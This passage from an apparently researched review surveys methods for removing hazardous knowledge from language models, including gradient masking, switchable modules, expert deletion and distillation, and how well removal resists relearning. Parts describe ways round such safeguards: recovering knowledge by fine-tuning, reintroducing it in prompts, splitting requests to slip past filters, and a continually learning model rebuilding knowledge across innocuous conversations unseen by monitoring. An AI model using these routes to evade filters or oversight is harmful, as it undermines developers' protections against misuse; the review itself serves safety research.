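
| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Masking matched the strict filter while still training the model on the neighboring subjects. But some of the masked model's resistance may come from its being slightly weaker. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models stopped early in training at the same general ability, its later recovery looked like that of the weakly filtered model. All these results measure how well the model predicts text, because it was too small for tests such as WMDP.

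They measured how much unlabelled text leaks into the weights that stay by training a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and trying to remove the Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the final model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leak of less than 1%. With filtering, by contrast, the model trains as usual on everything the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

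Gradient measurements partly support absorption as the reason. Unlabelled Spanish text updated the removable weights much more strongly than English text did. But the weights that are kept after removal received updates of similar size from both languages, so the size of an update doesn't show how much knowledge it adds.

### Modules that a developer can switch off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small MLP for each sensitive subject alongside the ordinary MLP in every layer. The output is

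$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the ordinary MLP, which is always on, and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Setting $m_i$ to 0 switches a module off. A company could keep the virology module on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else, and could delete it before publishing the weights.

The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 combinations, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each. Switching off a module worked about as well as filtering out its subject, even after retraining on a small sample of the missing text. The same retraining mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible.

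Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on a subject means that the model predicts text about that subject as well as the unfiltered model did 60% of the way through training. The ratio stays above zero even if the model has never seen the subject, because much of any text is ordinary language. In a small test with children's stories, one removed topic had a ratio of 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering.

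When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering. However, the unlabelled half was chosen at random, so every kind of hazardous text still had labelled examples. A real classifier would tend to miss unusual material, which is least like the labelled text and which the modules are probably least likely to absorb. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

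Across seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and the ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. But in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones, so a developer can't use the trend to determine whether a large model's knowledge has fallen below a dangerous level.

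A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in the main experiment. It trains a base model on filtered data and then adds each sensitive subject through an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the base unchanged. This has an advantage over GRAM for a public release because the base model is never trained on correctly labelled hazardous text. GRAM did better when labels were missing or several subjects were switched on together.

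Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same work, says the company has not applied GRAM to any production model and may never do so. Nobody has tested it at the scale of current leading models, and its effect on later instruction training is unknown.

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) used much finer divisions. Their model has 1 billion parameters and treats each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate source. Each MLP layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, and each article uses its own pseudo-random set of 100 from the pool. They expect a fact found in only one article to be stored mainly in that article's set, because fewer other articles change those neurons than change the shared ones. To unlearn an article, a developer stops using its set.

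On facts from the unlearned article and from related ones, the model behaved much like one retrained without the article. But if the weights are published, switching off the article's neurons would only suppress the knowledge, because the associations are still there and anyone who can reconstruct the set of neurons can switch it back on. Ghosal and colleagues say that a developer can instead set those neurons' weights to zero. If the sets are random, this also removes an average of 1.25% of the neurons that each remaining article uses. After about 55 deletions, each remaining article would have lost half of its neurons on average. Permanent deletion therefore suits a few large sources, such as a whole field, better than thousands of small ones.

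### Moving knowledge in a finished model

All of these methods must start before the model learns the hazardous material. REX, from Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, starts from a pretrained mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, in each layer, and a router picks a few of them for each token. REX works in four steps:

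1. It finds the experts that hazardous text uses more often than general text does, adds copies of them as new experts, and weakens the originals.
2. It trains the new experts on hazardous text and the original experts on general text, and teaches the router to keep the two apart.
3. It deletes the new experts and applies RMU to clean up what remains.
4. It reattaches the new experts for ordinary instruction training, then deletes them again before release.

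Jin and colleagues left life-science material out of the instruction training. After 250 million tokens of this training, the public version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on WMDP's biology questions rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. The score of a version unlearned with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

Their ablations, which leave out one step at a time, show where this advantage comes from. The table gives scores on the same questions for all three models they tested. The rows for RMU alone differ slightly from the figures above because they use the same RMU settings as REX's clean-up.

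| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| The same, fine-tuned with the new experts, which are then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

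Moving knowledge into the new experts and deleting them lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy from 83.2% to 62.9%, a loss of about a third of its accuracy above chance. RMU then lowered it to 32.4%. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned that model without reattaching the experts, its accuracy returned to 63.0%, almost exactly its level before RMU. Intern-S2 also returned close to its pre-RMU accuracy, while Gemma 4 regained less. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, ordinary fine-tuning seems to have reversed all of the drop from RMU but none of the drop from deleting the experts.

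The 42.8% figure applies to a developer who fine-tunes the complete model and deletes the experts just before release. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so 63.0% is a better guide to what their fine-tuning might bring back. In that case, REX still improves on RMU alone by about 16 points on Qwen3.5, but much of the knowledge returns.

Jin and colleagues also report that deleting the new experts lowers Qwen3.5's score by 48.4 points, from 80.8% to 32.4%. RMU had already scrambled everything in that model except the new experts, so the drop includes RMU's contribution. A control on Intern-S2 better isolates the effect of the experts because it was run before any use of RMU. Deleting the new experts there lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of original experts at random left it at 78.9%.

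Test-taking shortcuts can raise scores on these questions enough that a model without the knowledge could score 42.8%. The 63.0% score is much harder to explain by guessing.

REX moves hazardous knowledge to a known place but doesn't ensure that it is stored only there. The original experts lose their copies only through fading during training on other text. The attention layers, the embeddings and any experts that process every token stay frozen while the knowledge is moved, so they keep whatever they held before. The method also damages closely related knowledge, as we would expect if related facts have overlapping keys. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions in MMLU but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in MMLU scores after the biology knowledge was removed.

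### Teaching a fresh model

A developer can avoid searching for where knowledge is stored by discarding all the weights and using distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns to reproduce another model's predictions. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) combines distillation with unlearning, after an experiment that separates a model's behavior from its weights unusually well.

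In one experiment, researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a second one on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model did. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's advantage therefore came from its starting weights, which shows that knowledge can remain in a model's weights even when its behavior matches that of a model that never had it.

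In practice a developer has no English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used standard methods to make a model unlearn Korean, then distilled the result into a newly initialized student model. The student resisted relearning far better than the unlearned model, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. They found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from models that could do arithmetic.

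If $Y$ is a deleted answer, the student can't hold more information about it than its training supplied:

$$I(\text{student};\, Y) \leq I(\text{training text},\ \text{teacher's predictions};\, Y).$$

The training text may still include hazardous passages, but the student learns to match the teacher's predictions on them rather than the actual next words. If the teacher stores an association but its predictions on that text never reflect it, the student can't learn it.

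By the same argument, distillation can't remove knowledge that still shows in the teacher's predictions, because the student copies the whole set of probabilities, not only the top answer. If the teacher ranks "Warsaw" just below "Tokyo", the student learns to rank it a close second too. If the teacher gives "Warsaw" a conspicuously low probability, the student also learns that. Unlearning therefore has to remove the answer from the full set of predictions. Distillation did help less when the teacher was poor, as with RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher had kept some multiplication and lost much of its addition.

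Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a partial restart called UNDO. It shrinks the unlearned model's weights and adds random noise $N$,

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1 - \alpha)\, \theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha \beta N,$$

and then repairs the damaged model by distillation. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the old weights and costs more to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. These results come from small models with artificial divisions between wanted and unwanted skills. UNDO also made unlearning more durable on WMDP.

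A developer can use distillation without knowing where a fact is stored or which keys retrieve it, so the first two conditions for clean deletion don't have to be met. Overlap between keys still matters, because any related knowledge the teacher loses during unlearning is also missing from the predictions used to train the student.

### What the remaining weights have learned

After training of this kind, the developer at least knows which weights should hold the unwanted knowledge. This is better than inferring the location later because, as Boglioni and colleagues point out, checking one localization method against locations chosen by another shows only whether the two agree. But designating weights for hazardous knowledge doesn't guarantee that the rest of the model is free of it. The attention layers and embeddings process every kind of text, and the training methods differ in how much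 they let hazardous text change the weights that are kept.

| Method | Hazardous text that could change the weights that stay |
|---|---|
| Filtering | What the filter missed |
| Selective gradient masking | What had no label |
| GRAM, in the 800-million-parameter test | What had no label, and about half of the labelled text |
| Ghosal and colleagues' article-level method | All of it |
| REX | All of it, during the original pretraining |
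| Unlearning, then distillation | None directly, though the student may read it while copying the teacher |

GRAM deliberately lets some sensitive text update the shared weights. This makes the model better at the subject while the subject's module is on, but weakens isolation. GRAM's close match with filtering suggests that little usable knowledge leaks into the shared weights this way, but the retraining in that test was brief.

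Selective gradient masking stops labelled text from directly updating the weights that remain after removal, but that text could still affect them indirectly. The removable weights stay active on unlabelled text, where they affect the model's errors and therefore the updates to the remaining weights. So even with perfect labels, the remaining weights could differ slightly from those of a model that never saw the material.

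Earlier work found that editing embeddings makes unlearned concepts harder to relearn. In the bilingual experiment, Shilov and colleagues let Spanish text update the embeddings and kept those embeddings after deletion. The embeddings may hold no complete facts, but they could preserve parts of the keys, which would help a model relearn the facts. Researchers could measure this contribution by putting a filtered model's embeddings into a masked model, repairing it briefly, and repeating the relearning test.

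None of these training methods meets the last condition for clean deletion, which is that nothing else in the network can regenerate the answer. When Ghosal and colleagues switched off the neurons for a single Wikipedia article, their model still got some facts right that had appeared in only that article. A model retrained without the article also got those facts right, so it must have inferred them from other articles.

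## Why removing facts may not remove a hazardous capability

The methods so far treat hazardous knowledge as a collection of associations to delete or leave out. Developers want to remove this knowledge because of what someone could do with the model. Roland and colleagues define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. A task requires facts, but also general skills such as reading, planning and noticing mistakes. A model with those skills may be able to work out a missing fact or look it up.

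### A task with twenty steps

Suppose that repairing an old clock takes $n$ steps, and that each step depends on one fact. A model knows any given fact with probability $k$ and can recover a missing one with probability $r$. If the steps are independent and nothing else goes wrong, the model completes the repair with probability

$$\big(k + (1-k)\,r\big)^n.$$

On a 20-step task, a model that knows 90% of the facts but can't recover the rest succeeds 12% of the time. A model that knows only 30% but can recover 95% of the rest succeeds 49% of the time, even though it would score much lower on a quiz about clocks.

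Unlearning and filtering mainly lower $k$, which is very effective when $r$ is small. If the first model knew 80% of the facts instead of 90%, its success rate would fall from 12% to about 1%. But when $r$ is large, even a big loss of facts may leave much of the capability intact.

Some evidence suggests that the general skills survive. When Roland and colleagues switched off one of GRAM's modules, prediction loss rose mostly on a small number of words specific to that module's subject. The model presumably still handled the rest of the text about as well as before.

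General skills may also be impossible to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text from training data has not reliably stopped models from producing it, whereas their own filter worked for biology. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for tendencies that require no precise knowledge. Models don't learn to plan a sequence of steps from a small set of documents either, so that skill would probably survive filtering. Where a hazardous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, Roland and colleagues warn that there may be no method that separates them cleanly.

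### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that even perfect unlearning can't stop a model from using forbidden knowledge, because a user can reintroduce it in the prompt. In their example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger, the model still needs "big" and "striped" to understand zebras, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing the shared features too would damage what the model knows about zebras.

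If $M$ is the original model and $\hat M$ the unlearned one, the claim is that for a question $x$ about the removed concept, some prompt gives

$$\hat M(\text{prompt} + x) \approx M(x).$$

This is consistent with even the strictest definition of removal, because the missing information comes from the prompt, not the weights. The argument therefore also applies to a model that never saw the concept in training. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will still need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect these filters to be imperfect too, since a user can split a request into harmless-looking parts, and a refusal can reveal which information matters.

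The argument is presented without experiments, and it is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. One sentence is enough to restore the concept of a tiger because the model still has all the simpler concepts that make it up. An organization's founding year has no such parts, so the user would have to supply the year itself. The risk is greatest when a short hint lets the model supply a lot of knowledge that the user lacks.

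O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use information they were given. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, made models much worse at using the abstract, including a filtered one. So a method that mostly suppresses knowledge can limit a model's use of supplied information when filtering does not. However, none of the models resisted fine-tuning combined with access to the abstract.

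The test shows that filtered models can still read technical biology, but it provides little evidence about harder tasks because each abstract contained the answer. A person could also have read the abstract without a model. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about search tools, which people can use directly. A model adds more if it can find the right papers among thousands and combine their findings, which this test did not measure.

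### Working out facts that no document states

A model may also infer a missing fact from its other training data. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by fine-tuning models on the distances between cities. They replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with labels such as "City 50337". Each training example gave the distance or direction from one of these five cities to a known city at least 2,000 km away, with some noise added. A distance places the unknown city on a circle around the known one, so several distances together nearly determine its position, but no single example identifies it.

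The researchers trained ten copies of GPT-3.5, each on 25,225 examples. When asked which city a label stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average. They also gave a probability of 57% to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighboring countries. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, and the training examples were not in the prompt.

Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them worked much worse. This suggests that the fine-tuned models inferred the cities during training, rather than recalling the distances and combining them when asked.

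The models already knew a lot about Paris before the experiment. In associative memory terms, training may simply have linked a new key, "City 50337", to existing associations. If a filter had removed everything about Paris, there would have been nothing to link to. But another task required more than finding a familiar name. Models trained only on the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions could often write down the function, even when it was unlikely to be familiar, such as $x + 883$.

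Treutlein and colleagues described the ability as unreliable and thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to use it where safety was at stake, because that would require much more complex inferences. Their judgement offers little reassurance about current models, which are far more capable. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were tested on.

Inference can make removal less effective even if it recovers only part of the fact. If other facts in the model narrow 10,000 possible answers to four, a perfect deletion leaves only 2 of the fact's roughly 13 bits missing, and a small hint or a single experiment might supply them.

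### Unlearned models as agents

Companies increasingly use models as agents, which call tools and work through several steps before they answer. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen unlearning methods in this setting, using invented personal details instead of hazardous knowledge. They made up 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer, and tried to make models forget 1,000 of them.

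In each test, the details to be forgotten were in only one of four places: the model's weights, its prompt, a searchable collection of texts or a structured database. The agent had three tools and could take up to six steps. The researchers checked its reasoning, tool calls, tool results, search results, final answer and a summary they asked for afterwards. A question counted as a leak if the requested detail appeared in any of these.

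The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with the details in its weights. Exposure is the average share of the requested detail that appeared in the worst of these six outputs. A run failed if the agent did not complete the procedure properly.

| Method | What it does | Exposure | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 75–77% | 45–46% |
| ECO | Corrupts the person's name in the prompt | 9% | 38% |
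| O3 | Switches off the weights that hold the details | 0% | 34% |
| StaR | Filters the written reasoning | 62% | 43% |
| LEACE | Edits activations | 75% | 46% |
| RepE | Edits activations | 75% | 28% |
| MLP-probe | Edits activations | 0% | 100% |
| R-LACE | Edits activations | 2% | 100% |
| Cha | Retrains selected weights | 35% | 46% |
| Gradient ascent | Retrains weights | 0% | 100% |
| Gradient difference | Retrains weights | 0% | 94% |
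| NPO | Retrains weights | 39% | 31% |
| NPO with an extra retain penalty | Retrains weights | 59% | 45% |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | Retrains weights | 7% | 98% |
| Never trained on these people | | 7% | 63% |

Most of the methods that reduced exposure to near zero did so by breaking the agent. ECO and O3 were the exceptions, but both relied on a perfect list of which questions concerned forgotten people, and both left the details in the weights. When O3's detector was right only half the time, 35% of questions leaked. Both methods therefore only suppress the details, and anyone who could run the model without the detector could get them back.

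Multiple-choice questions showed that other models had kept the details too. After either version of NPO or the "I don't know" training, Llama still chose the right answer 95% to 98% of the time, compared with 11% for a model never trained on these people.

Yu and colleagues also tested twenty other published methods on details in the weights of three models. None demonstrably removed the details. In 32 of the 60 combinations of method and model, the agent failed on at least half of its runs. The best method was different for each model. On Llama, a method called FLAT kept the details from appearing word for word in any output, even when the researchers rephrased the questions. The model gave plausible wrong answers instead. Because a model could give such answers with or without the details in its weights, Yu and colleagues don't claim that FLAT removed them.

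Editing the weights could not remove details stored outside them. With no unlearning method applied, Llama leaked the details on 22% of questions when they were in the prompt, 60% when they were in the searchable texts and 86% when they were in the database. Standard tests of the weights did not detect the details because the weights had never held them. For details in the database, filtering the agent's reasoning reduced the share of final answers containing a leak from 83% to 46%, but the overall leak rate did not fall because the details still appeared in the tool results.

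Some of these leaks are a database returning a record on request, which matters only if someone unauthorized can see the record. The Llama agent failed on nearly half its runs before any unlearning, so it poorly represents current agents. The unlearning methods that broke it may have done so partly because they trained it on plain questions and answers, without examples of tool use. The most relevant result for hazardous knowledge is that removing facts from the weights doesn't change what an agent can look up.

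### What multiple-choice scores show about capability

Benchmarks such as WMDP measure factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that a real biological risk may also depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools, which multiple-choice questions don't test. In the clock example, a model's score when it has no reference material mainly estimates $k$, the share of the facts it knows. The score doesn't measure $r$ or show whether the model can carry out twenty steps in the right order.

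A high score after unlearning is still useful evidence, because it shows the model has kept knowledge that may not appear in the text it generates, as in the agent experiments. A low score is weaker evidence about capability, since the same model might do well with a search tool. The prediction loss that Roland and colleagues use instead has a similar limitation. They call it a strong predictor of task performance but acknowledge that it may not give a complete picture.

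A more direct test would give the original model, the unlearned model and a filtered model the same long task, with and without reference material. The task could be harmless, such as finding a fault in an engine after removing the facts about engines. People with only a search engine would be another baseline, because the risk depends on how much the model adds to what they could already do.

### What it costs to rebuild knowledge

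Removal can still help by making a capability harder to use. When Roland and colleagues described GRAM on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether it would remain useful once models could learn continually and work out missing knowledge. One reply argued that it would, because a model without virology would have to read perhaps millions of tokens on the subject before it could help, which takes far more computation than recalling it. The reply added that the developer of a closed model could detect this reading before the model gave a dangerous answer. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that a company could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge and withhold it from everyone else.

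These safeguards don't work for open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle to restoring such models' knowledge by fine-tuning may be getting good data, not computing power. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and truly hazardous data might be harder to produce. But they say the relationship between the cost of such data and its effect is poorly understood. Also, once someone has made a dataset, others can copy it.

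The reply on LessWrong covered only knowledge in the prompt, so it did not answer the question about continual learning. If a model keeps nothing after a conversation ends, each user has to rebuild the knowledge every time, and each attempt is a new chance for monitoring to detect it. A model that stores what it learns in its weights would need to rebuild the knowledge only once, perhaps over many conversations that look harmless individually. It could then use the knowledge without any revealing material in the prompt.

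The developer of such a model would have to keep filtering what it learns from after release to keep it free of hazardous knowledge. Even a perfect filter on individual documents might not be enough, because the model could infer hazardous knowledge by combining harmless documents, much as GPT-3.5 identified Paris from a list of distances.
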